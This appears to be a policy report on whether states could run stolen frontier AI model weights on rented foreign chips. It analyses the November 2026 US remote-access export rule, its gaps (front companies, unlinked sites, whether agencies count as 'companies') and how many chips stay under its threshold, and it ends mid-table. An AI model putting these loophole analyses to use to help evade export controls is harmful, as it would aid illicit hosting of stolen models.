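# Running stolen AI models on rented or foreign-hosted chips

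## Stolen model weights, rented chips and what has been seen so far

AI models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude are stored as files of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it without the company that made it, so the weights of the most capable models, usually called frontier models, are worth stealing. But a state that had copied a frontier model would still need many advanced AI chips to get much work out of it. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since October 2022, and also restricts sales to Russia, Iran and North Korea.

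A state in that position could try to use chips located elsewhere, either by renting them over the internet from a company abroad or by having a friendly government house them. Nobody has publicly documented a state doing this with a stolen model. Whether one could, and whether checks on customers and rules on remote use would stop it, depends a good deal on the difference between building a model and running one.

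### Training, inference and the need for chips

Training is the process of building a model. A developer starts with more or less random weights, feeds the model huge quantities of text, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. The chips all work on the same weights and must exchange results constantly, so developers pack them close together and join them with very fast connections.

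Inference means running a trained model. The weights stay fixed while the model takes in text and produces output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. One copy needs only as many chips as it takes to hold the weights and read them fast enough. A hundred copies need about a hundred times as many chips, but the copies do not have to communicate, so they could be in one building or spread across twenty. Someone who steals the weights skips the original training, which is the part of the work that needs a giant cluster.

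A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a laptop drive, but running it from that drive is slow. A good consumer drive reads about five gigabytes a second, so one pass over the file takes more than three minutes, and a model of the simplest design makes one pass for every token. Many current models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which might cut the wait to seconds. AI chips are faster because they have attached memory that they can read at trillions of bytes a second, and engineers split a model that is too big for one chip across several. A patient hobbyist could therefore get an answer from a stolen frontier model on modest equipment. But an intelligence agency that wanted to run thousands of copies at once, to read intercepted messages or look for software flaws, would need data-center chips, and it would need more of them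 the more it used the model.

Copying weights is different from distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. A thief who copies the weights has the original model, without the developer's monitoring and account bans, while a distiller has only an imitation and must use computing power to train it. Distillation can also be legitimate. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* (2026) reports that the House Select Committee on China accepts that the method has proper uses, but objects to distillation through fraudulent accounts, proxy networks or breaches of a company's terms of service.

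### Chips in one country, users in another

Export controls developed around physical goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, can require a licence to ship a chip across a border. That works against a buyer who wants the chip in Shanghai. But if a company lawfully ships the same chip to a data center in Malaysia, a customer in Shanghai can log in, upload files, run a job and download the results without any chip going to China.

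Remote access means using the computing power of chips in someone else's data center over a network, without ever receiving the chips. For years it was largely outside export controls, until BIS moved to cover some of it with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The gap matters for inference because a company can run a finished model on whatever computing power it finds, in several places if necessary, whereas training a frontier model requires one enormous cluster, which few places have.

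### Four places to run a copy

One option is to rent chips from a cloud company in the United States or an allied country. This could be a giant such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or a neocloud, a smaller company whose main business is renting out AI chips. The renter would need infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies servers, processors and storage and the customer installs its own software. A service that sells answers from a ready-made model would not work, because it would not offer the stolen model. An IaaS provider does not ordinarily look at what the customer has loaded, but it answers to American or allied regulators, has a reputation to protect and often has a compliance department.

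Chinese cloud companies also run data centers abroad and rent them out much as their American competitors do. These data centers are attractive to the Chinese government because the companies are headquartered in China and subject to Chinese law, so the state can instruct them. Russia and Iran would not have that authority over a Chinese company.

A state could instead ask a friendly government to host the stolen model. The host might lend capacity in a national data center, or let a local company buy servers and reserve them for the state. This avoids an independent provider that might question the use. But the chips still have to reach the host country, and if they are American, the usual export controls apply, along with any conditions BIS attached to the licence.

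On peer-to-peer marketplaces, individuals and small firms rent out spare graphics processors by the hour. The machines are scattered and vary in quality, and renters and owners may know little about each other. This anonymity can help a thief hide, but the thief also has to put a very valuable file on a stranger's computer.

The main defence at all of these places is customer screening, which banks call "know your customer" or KYC. The provider checks who the customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. Ownership is often the hard part to establish. A firm with a Singapore address and a Singaporean director may belong to a company in Shenzhen, so the provider has to find the beneficial owner, the person or body that ultimately owns or controls the customer.

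Screening has two weaknesses here, however well companies carry it out. First, it relies on the provider wanting to know the answers, which is a fair assumption for a large American cloud company but a poor one for a host government that is a party to the arrangement. Second, the third question, about intended use, does little against inference. Running a large language model is one of the most common uses of rented AI chips, so a thief can describe the job truthfully and leave out only where the model came from. Screening therefore depends almost entirely on the questions about identity and ownership.

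### What the public knows about stolen weights

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get illegal access to their model weights, and for an account of their security measures against such attempts. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story by Alper that Reuters machine-translated into French, quotes him as saying that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with one click, and that theft by a hostile group outside any government could endanger everybody. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters.

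According to the same story, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, distilling their models, but the public knows of few cases of malicious actors stealing weights.

Congress has followed that pattern, spending most of its effort on distillation. Khanna himself pressed witnesses about it at a hearing on 16 April 2026, which Select Committee Democrats (2026) describe as an examination of China's "two-track campaign" to acquire frontier AI despite export controls. A report of 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The two chairmen who made this finding also want the government to back an American rival to the Chinese models, so their view of how much distillation contributed deserves some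 caution. The report also has a classified annex, so the committees have information that the public does not.

On 30 April, Senator Banks's office (2026) announced letters to nine AI companies, including Microsoft and the five that Khanna later questioned. The letters included questions about espionage and disloyal staff, whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they had policies to notify the US government of threats they detect. The last question is relevant to interpreting "few cases". Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a victim may never notice, and a company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. One would expect a short public list whether thefts are rare or are common but go unseen, so the list is weak evidence of the true number.

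The closest thing to a newer case concerns Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers and suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the one it discovered on 6 October, intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. The company at first said that it had found no evidence of access to customers' models, but later acknowledged an impact on "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* (2026) quotes both notices. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) and Inc. Russia go further and list model weights among the affected data.

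This does not count as theft of frontier weights. Part of the company's business is serving open-weight models, and *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) explains that anyone can download the weights of such models, so a thief gains nothing by stealing them. The private models were presumably versions that customers had adapted for themselves, and "incomplete models" could mean half-trained models or partly copied files. There is also no sign that a state was involved. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that Fireworks linked the early October breach to a cybercriminal group and did not say who was behind the later one. The case shows that models can leak from companies that host them, not only from their developers.

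Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that in the second breach the intruders came in through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines, and then ran an unauthorized workload on them, so they took computing time as well as data. Fireworks connected its breaches to a wider run of what Google's security researchers call LLMjacking, in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to AI models and often resell it. A state with stolen model weights might likewise steal chip time, avoiding the rental contract and the screening that comes with it. This would probably be a poor basis for lasting use, because the charges are large enough to get noticed. Greig reports that investigators saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in total at some victims before the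 access was cut off. Much of this activity also consists of using models that the victim already pays for, which is easier than installing a large stolen one.

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* (2026), which carries the Reuters summary, attributes this to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify it. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places both companies below level 3. Either placement is short of level 4, where protection against the hacking operations of capable states begins. Level 3 roughly means protection against organised criminals and insiders. If the report is right, a determined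 state has a realistic chance of stealing frontier weights, and the supply of chips becomes a much more important obstacle than it would be if the laboratories were secure.

There is no documented case of a state running stolen weights on somebody else's chips, so the evidence about this route is indirect. Legal texts establish what a provider must do, but not whether it complies. Arithmetic can roughly bound the number of chips needed if the guesses about the model's size are sound. Records of Chinese companies renting chips abroad prove that this has worked for commercial customers, but a government hiding a theft is a different kind of customer. Experiments and engineering proposals can establish that a monitoring method or a locked chip works under the conditions its designers tried. Whether a state would trust a foreign server with stolen weights can only be judged by reasoning about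 its incentives, which can make one choice look more likely than another but cannot show what any particular government has decided.

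## What US law says about renting chips abroad

The November 2026 rule brought remote access under US export controls, but only for large amounts of computing power used by companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Whether it also covers a government running a stolen model depends on the exact wording, including whether one passage uses "company" or "entity".

### The law before November 2026

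In a 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS said that selling computing capacity is not an export, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The service therefore falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's client alert, quotes this passage and describes it as widely cited guidance on cloud computing in general. On that view, the export happens when the chip goes to the data center, and renting out time on it afterwards is not another export.

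US export controls stopped direct sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary by export lawyers, the 2023 version also barred shipments of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. That plainly covers a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary that buys a server. It is much less clear whether a chip is "for" a Chinese company when a Malaysian firm owns it and rents the Chinese company time on it. The 2023 rule did not expressly address renting, and many companies took this to mean it was allowed.

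In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring American IaaS providers to run customer identification programs. Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details, identify its beneficial owner, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with malicious hacking. Renting servers to run a finished model would not have triggered a report, but the identity checks would still have applied.

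The identity checks were based on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021. The reporting duty was based on President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. BIS does not appear to have finalized any part of the proposal. American cloud companies therefore face no general identification requirement like the one for banks, and they screen customers because of sanctions law, specific export rules and their own policies.

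In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the weights of some AI models for the first time. The weights got their own Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the label BIS gives each kind of controlled item. ECCN 4E091 covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A closed model is one whose developer has not published the weights.

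BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and it never did. Its guidance from the same time told exporters, among other things, to look more closely at data centers above ten megawatts. It also warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a cloud provider would use their chips to train AI models for parties from China and other embargoed countries, where the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This guidance, like the reporting duty in the 2024 proposal, was about training. For the next eighteen months, US rules came closer to clearly prohibiting training a model on rented chips abroad than running a finished one.

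BIS addressed remote use again in January 2026, when it set conditions for licensing certain advanced chips to China. One condition is that the final recipient must screen customers rigorously enough to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). BIS set this condition about ten months before it wrote a comparable general rule for chips in Malaysia.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

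The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies already, while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it. (BIS now writes "super intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order.)

Its main provision is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. A company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, send them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows they are going to a data center that provides or will provide a large amount of computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5. That group is the US list of countries under an arms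 embargo, and it includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS will judge applications case by case, and no licence exceptions apply.

A "large amount" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. US rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. According to a National Law Review commentary, it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, far more than one copy of a model needs. The same commentary notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer receive more than twice as much in a year without a licence.

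An operator cannot get under the threshold simply by dividing its chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another client alert, explains that BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources, balance work between them and replicate data as a unified whole, even if their only links are digital. The rule also sets no minimum share of American content, so it covers a server built in Taiwan around American chips however small the American part is.

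The rule also covers chips that left the United States long ago. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, so a transfer can happen without the chip moving. If a data center in Thailand bought its chips to serve Thai banks and later rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company, the rental is a new transfer under § 744.24, and the operator needs a licence for it. Morrison Foerster adds that this holds even if the current holder of the chips was not involved in the original sale.

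Most of the practical work lies in a note to the section, Note 3, which describes what a chip seller must do to show that it did not "know" about a forbidden use. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by declining to ask. The checking has two layers:

- The data center must screen its own customers, including for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country.
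- The chip seller must obtain information about that screening and be able to hand it to BIS. If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, the seller is presumed to know of a forbidden use until it resolves the doubt.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that when a sale needs no licence, the seller must still tell the buyer that later renting more than the threshold amount to covered customers would need one, and that the buyer would have to apply for it.

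These duties focus on who owns the customer, which is the right thing to check when the job is inference. But "sufficient information" leaves room for argument about how thoroughly a provider must investigate, and the second layer works best when a data center wants to buy more chips. An operator that already has all the chips it needs is still bound by the rule, but it profits from its customers and is the only company checking them, because no seller is asking it questions.

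Data centers that were already selling this much computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule leaves important questions about which existing arrangements qualify for the grace period. The threat is limited to the operator's supply of new chips.

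BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them less of a threat. This is the only clause where a provider has to consider what the chips are computing as well as for whom. Recommendation is also a kind of inference, so a provider that does not look inside its customers' servers would mostly have to take their word that they are running recommender systems.

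Separately from § 744.24, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also reports a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties, but BIS's summary names only the other five countries. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule also restores older licence requirements for three groups of countries, which together include most of Central Asia and the Gulf. These requirements cover many of the friendly countries where the Russian or Iranian government would be likely to seek hosting.

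BIS says in the rule that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements, a worse position in the US export control system, or bans on particular companies. These threats create no duty for the host government. A government involved in running a stolen model would have to weigh them against what it was getting in return.

### Whether the threshold is per customer

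The rule could mean either that each covered customer may rent up to 12,000,000 TPP at a data center before anyone needs a licence, or that all the covered customers there share that amount.

Law firms seem to disagree about whether the test counts each company from a restricted country separately or all of them together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the test as more than 12,000,000 TPP going to "a" company from a restricted country, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) also uses the singular. Morrison Foerster uses the plural and suggests that operators consider serving customers from covered countries on separate capacity, which makes most sense if those customers count together. BIS itself uses both forms, with "companies" in the summary of the rule and "an entity" in the preamble's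 description of § 744.24.

The shared reading seems more likely. The threshold measures what a data center provides, and the commentary that reproduces the section most closely uses the plural. The shared reading also fits the threshold's purpose better, since a per-customer limit would let one site serve any number of Chinese companies, each just under the threshold. BIS could settle the question with a sentence in the final rule, but until it does, operators can argue for either reading.

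The difference between the two readings matters less for a stolen model than one might expect. Under either reading, a small rental needs no licence if the data center has no other Chinese customers, though under the shared reading it could need one if the data center already has many. The definition of linked data centers also does not add up what one customer rents from unrelated companies, because their sites do not operate as a unified whole. This is a much bigger weakness for inference than for training, because a training run is likely to show up as one large block at one site or a linked group, while separate copies of a model can run at unrelated sites, where the rule would not count them together.

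BIS seems to have had training mainly in mind. Its summary says the restrictions will undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. But the preamble refers to computing power that can be used for "training or running" them, and the law firms describe § 744.24 as applying to both. So the rule covers inference at large volumes, which the May 2025 guidance did not clearly do. However, the same threshold applies to both uses, and it suits training better.

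### Whether a government agency is a "company"

A state that had stolen a model would probably want its intelligence service or armed forces to use it, and neither is a company in the ordinary sense. The rule's summary refers to "companies", and so do the legal commentaries that follow § 744.24 most closely. The preamble uses "entity", which could include a ministry. Jones Day describes the covered customers more broadly still, as entities located in D:5 countries or owned or controlled by people or entities there.

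The text of § 744.24, which counts for more than its preamble or a law firm's paraphrase, covers a state-owned firm but does not clearly cover an agency that rents in its own name. Few intelligence agencies would do that. A firm set up abroad and owned by an agency is a harder case, because its ultimate parent is not obviously a "parent company". The diligence note is broader than the licence requirement it supports. Providers have to ask about ownership or control by "persons" in covered countries, and the EAR define a person to include governments and their agencies. A data center could therefore learn that its customer belongs to a foreign ministry and still have an argument that it needs no licence. BIS probably did not intend this, and it can still require a licence for a particular transaction by informing the company involved.

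Other controls fill some of the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024), the part of the EAR that deals with end users and end uses, restricts exports for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, and exports to military and military-intelligence users in China, Russia and some other countries. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American items. Most of these controls apply to shipping a chip, so if renting does not count as shipping, they do not obviously apply to a customer who only logs in.

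The important exception is that a US company or citizen may not knowingly support the military intelligence services of China, Russia and several other countries without a licence. Support includes performing a service, so an American cloud company that knowingly rented servers to Chinese military intelligence without a licence would break this rule, however many chips were involved and wherever they were. BIS's definition of military intelligence covers only the intelligence organisations of the armed forces, which leaves out civilian services such as China's Ministry of State Security. BIS proposed in 2024 to include them. Sanctions go further for Iran and North Korea, barring Americans from selling nearly any service to their governments.

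The Entity List also has an ownership gap, because a subsidiary of a listed organisation does not currently count as listed automatically. BIS wrote a rule that would automatically extend some organisations' listings to their affiliates, but then suspended it. PRIA's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech*, from a service that summarises federal regulations, reports that the suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027.

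### Whether a front company can sell only the answers

A company outside China, with no Chinese owner on paper, could rent the chips, run the stolen model and send only the model's answers to a customer in Beijing, so that nobody in China ever logs in to a server. Before November 2026, this arrangement would have been about as far from an export to China as possible.

Above the threshold, the new rule appears to cover renting through an intermediary, because BIS wrote § 744.24 to include "direct or indirect" access and computing power provided "to or for" a covered company. Katten writes that the rule reaches customers that train or provide models for companies from restricted countries. Jones Day also says that a licence is necessary when someone uses remote access to train or supply models that go to D:5 entities.

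One could still argue that sending answers is different from supplying a model, since the buyer in Beijing never gets the weights and may not know which chips produced the text. I would not expect that argument to succeed for a firm that exists to serve one Chinese customer, but it is stronger in ordinary commerce. Many legitimate companies run AI services in foreign data centers and have some Chinese users. If every answer counts as indirect access, these companies would have to add up the computing power behind all of those answers. They therefore have a reason to ask BIS for a narrower reading during the comment period, but a careless narrowing could exempt the front company too.

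Another limit is that the chip seller and the data center are liable only if they know, or have reason to think it highly probable, that the front company works for a covered customer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that operators may now need to identify their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information. If the front company has local owners and its paperwork is in order, the rule forbids the arrangement but gives the provider few ways to discover it. If the final user is a ministry, the doubt about the word "companies" also applies.

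### Chips inside the United States

National Law Review says that § 744.24 does not cover data centers in the United States, and the wording supports this. The licence requirement applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. None of the three covers chips that went from a factory to Virginia and stayed there. Note 3 refers to the "foreign data center", and the preamble says the rule is meant to control computing power in foreign data centers. Katten's broader-sounding phrase "a data center anywhere" describes where the chips may be going after somebody has exported or transferred them.

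A provider may need a licence to rent a Chinese company more than 12,000,000 TPP in Johor, but this rule does not apply if the company rents the same chips in Ohio. The difference exists because the rule was written around exports. Rentals in Ohio are less worrying because American providers are subject to sanctions and the ban on supporting military intelligence, and US investigators can get a warrant for their records. Few spies would choose to keep a stolen American model there.

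US law does not require American data centers to identify their foreign customers. The January 2024 proposal would have required this for every foreign customer, with no threshold. It would have done more against inference on American soil than the November 2026 rule does, even though officials wrote it mainly with hackers and model training in mind.

### What control on stolen weights remains

The rule added § 744.24, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, and removed ECCN 4E091, so model weights no longer have their own export classification. According to Holland & Knight, it also removed a related "foreign direct product" rule that had extended the control to some weights produced outside the United States.

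The licence requirement under ECCN 4E091 would have done little to stop a thief, who would not apply for a licence. It would have mattered more for the people the thief deals with afterwards, because a general prohibition in the EAR bars anyone from knowingly storing, using, selling or servicing an illegally exported item. While ECCN 4E091 was in force, copying the weights of a top closed model to a server abroad without a licence would have been an illegal export, and a cloud company that hosted the file knowing this would have committed its own violation. Without the classification, hosting the file would break that prohibition only if some other licence requirement applied to the copying.

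Sending stolen model weights abroad would require a US export licence in some cases. Unpublished weights are software or technology of American origin, and probably fall in the residual category for items without a classification. Items in that category need a licence if they are going to North Korea, to an organisation on the Entity List, or to a forbidden use such as weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence. A theft by a military hacking unit would probably meet one of these conditions, but a theft by a private contractor that later sold the file might not.

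Criminal law covers the theft itself. Breaking into a developer's computers is an offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign government, and also to receive or possess them knowing that they are stolen. It can apply to conduct abroad if an act that furthered the offence took place in the United States. A foreign provider that knew what it was hosting would therefore risk prosecution. A provider that did not know would commit no offence, and one that rents out bare servers ordinarily has no reason to find out. The loss of ECCN 4E091 makes little practical difference, partly because BIS never enforced it and partly because it too would have depended on the host's knowledge.

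### Whether these rentals were already illegal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. BIS also makes the stronger claim that the words "for an entity" have covered rentals since 2023. On that view, a data center in Malaysia that mainly served a Chinese company was already breaking US rules. According to National Law Review, BIS now applies a 50 percent test to the older provision, § 744.23(a)(3), under which the covered company has to be the data center's main user.

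The objection is that BIS had indicated otherwise. WilmerHale contrasts the 2009 opinion with the new rule, and the Biden and Trump administrations watched the rentals grow. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments "significant but contestable", and A&O Shearman writes that companies from restricted countries had been able to use advanced chips through rented capacity. BIS's own rule also somewhat weakens its case. In the preamble, BIS calls § 744.24 a "new control" and a "logical extension" of the old ones. The rule also gives people 90 days to get permission, which an agency does not usually do for something that had been illegal for three years.

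BIS can answer that a chip bought to serve one Chinese customer is, in an ordinary sense, "for" that customer, and that the 2009 opinion addressed whether the service is an export, not why the hardware was shipped. This argument is reasonable when one Chinese company fills the building but weak when a data center has a few Chinese tenants among many. The 50 percent test looks like an attempt to cover only the stronger cases.

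A more serious dispute is whether BIS has the authority to issue the new rule. WilmerHale writes that BIS appears to be asserting wider powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, because the rule in effect regulates a service that foreign companies sell. It also notes that BIS had supported a bill to add remote access to the statute, apparently because it thought the bill was necessary. BIS's announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government about whether to issue it.

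If the authority fails, it will probably fail only in part. Conditioning a chip's sale on what the buyer will do with it is an old and well-accepted use of export controls, so the requirement for new shipments is legally secure. The clause about later changes of use is more vulnerable to challenge, because under it BIS treats a foreign company's decision to take on a new customer as a transfer of an American item, although the item has not moved or changed owners. That clause also matters most for a stolen model, because whoever runs one needs only a modest number of chips and could use some that are already installed. A challenge would be difficult, since Congress exempted export control decisions from most ordinary court review. The question may first come up as a defence in an enforcement case.

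### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported, would add remote access to the 2018 statute alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could then require a licence for remote access directly, without having to treat a new customer as if the chip had moved. Because the bill applies to a foreign person's access rather than to a shipment, it could also give BIS a basis for covering chips inside the United States, depending on how BIS used it.

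The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate still had to act on its own version, S. 3519, so Li was premature in writing after the vote, in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, that geography no longer limited US chip controls. In mid-November WilmerHale still described the act as proposed. If the bill has not passed both chambers by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and has to start again.

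Critics of the bill say that it defines cloud computing too narrowly. Definitions of cloud computing usually describe a pool of shared machines that customers use as needed, but much AI capacity isn't provided that way. A customer may lease a whole hall of dedicated servers for three years and run everything on them itself, which is closer to renting a building than to using a cloud service. The November 2026 rule largely avoids this problem by leaving "remote access" undefined and counting the computing power a customer gets, whatever the contract calls the arrangement.

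## How many rented chips a stolen model needs

The November 2026 rule applies above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, so its effect on a government with a stolen model depends on how much the government could do with chips that stay within that limit. The sizes of the leading closed models are not public, so this section uses Mistral Large 4 as a stand-in. The French company Mistral released the model's roughly 1.05 trillion weights (also called parameters) on 29 October 2026. The best closed models are more capable and may be several times larger.

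### What has to fit in memory

To run at a useful speed, a model needs all its weights in the fast memory attached to the chips, plus some working memory for each conversation:

memory = (parameters × bytes per parameter) + (conversations × tokens per conversation × bytes per token)

The first term depends on the whole model, even though Mistral Large 4 uses only a small part of itself at a time. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so its weights are divided among many sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. According to Maier's *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026), the router picks 4 of 128 experts, plus one that every token uses, so about 49 billion parameters are active at once. But all the experts must be loaded, because the router may pick any of them. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips, explains that the total number of parameters therefore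 determines how many chips a customer must rent, while the active number determines how fast the model runs.

At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the file takes up 1,115 GB in the version described in *Mistral Large 4* by Unsloth, which makes compressed copies of open models. The official 4-bit version is about 610 GB, and Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral asks for four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips to run it.

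The second term exists because a model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token. ApX, a site that estimates hardware needs, estimates that these results take 69 KB per token for Mistral Large 3, Large 4's 675-billion-parameter predecessor. If Large 4 needs the same, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes 6.9 GB. An agent, a model working through a long task with tools, could reasonably reach that length after reading a few dozen files of code.

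The figure of 69 KB per token is the least certain input, because ApX also budgets 30.5 GB for a single 8,000-token conversation, more than fifty times what that rate implies. The lower figure is more believable. Mistral sells Large 4 with a million-token limit, and at the higher rate a conversation that long would need about 3,700 GB, more memory than any eight-GPU server has.

A server with eight B200s has 1,536 GB of memory, based on the 192 GB per chip listed by Spheron, another chip rental company. In *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, the cloud company Vultr's guide to running the older model, the software can use 90 percent of the memory, or 1,382 GB here. The 8-bit weights leave 267 GB of that for conversations, enough for 38 agents with 100,000 tokens each. The 4-bit weights leave room for 111. Some B200 servers offer only about 180 GB per chip, which would cut the number of agents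 with the 8-bit weights from 38 to 26.

### How fast one copy runs

The only published speed for Large 4 itself is about 15 tokens a second, on one Apple desktop computer with 512 GB of memory. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) reports that staff at Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, got this result. The official 4-bit file is too big for that machine, so they must have used a more compressed one. That speed produces about 1.3 million tokens a day, so one patient analyst could use a stolen model of this size without renting any chips.

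A server's speed can be roughly estimated from how quickly its chips read their own memory. To generate the next token for every conversation, a full server has to read, at worst, everything in its memory. A B200 reads about 8 trillion bytes a second, so reading the 173 GB in use takes about 22 milliseconds, which limits each agent to at most 46 tokens a second. Real software is slower. If it reaches two-thirds of that speed, the server gives 38 agents 30 tokens a second each, or 1,140 in total.

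Mistral's prices suggest that 1,140 tokens a second is too low an estimate for ordinary use. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens, so a server producing 1,140 a second would bring in less than $9 an hour from output. If a B200 rents for $3 an hour, the eight-chip server costs $24 an hour. Mistral also charges for input, but its servers presumably produce more output too, probably because most customers' conversations are much shorter than 100,000 tokens.

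NVIDIA's own figures give an upper bound on how many users each chip can serve. In December 2025 it claimed that its GB200 racks generate more than 5,000,000 tokens per second per megawatt when running Mistral Large 3, a smaller model, with each user getting 40 tokens a second. If a rack of 72 chips draws 130 kilowatts, each chip generates about 9,000 tokens a second, enough for 225 users. But even if the weights took no space, each user would have memory for only about 11,000 tokens, so the figure can apply to short chats but not to long-running agents.

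### Why copies can be separate

The chips running one copy of a model exchange partial results for every token, so engineers prefer to keep each copy inside one server, where the connections are fastest. Spheron advises spreading Mistral Large 3 over several servers only when a customer needs more output than one can produce. Separate copies don't need fast links to each other. A training run, however, gets harder to spread out as the model grows, because after each batch its chips must combine corrections to the weights that are about as large as the model.

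### The threshold in chips and copies

Exceeding the threshold takes 758 H100s or H200s. With newer chips, it takes 334 B200s or 223 B300s, according to National Law Review (2026). Four GB200 racks stay under the threshold, at about 10.4 million TPP, and adding a fifth exceeds it.

The table gives the largest number of complete eight-GPU servers below the threshold and what they could run. As before, it assumes that 90 percent of memory is in use, each agent needs 6.9 GB, and a B300 has 288 GB of memory. A copy that doesn't fit in one server runs on two or three.

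| Chip | Servers below threshold | Copies, 8-bit | Agents, 8-bit | Copies, 4-bit | Agents, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (80 GB) | 94 | 31 | 2,700 | 47 | 3,700 |
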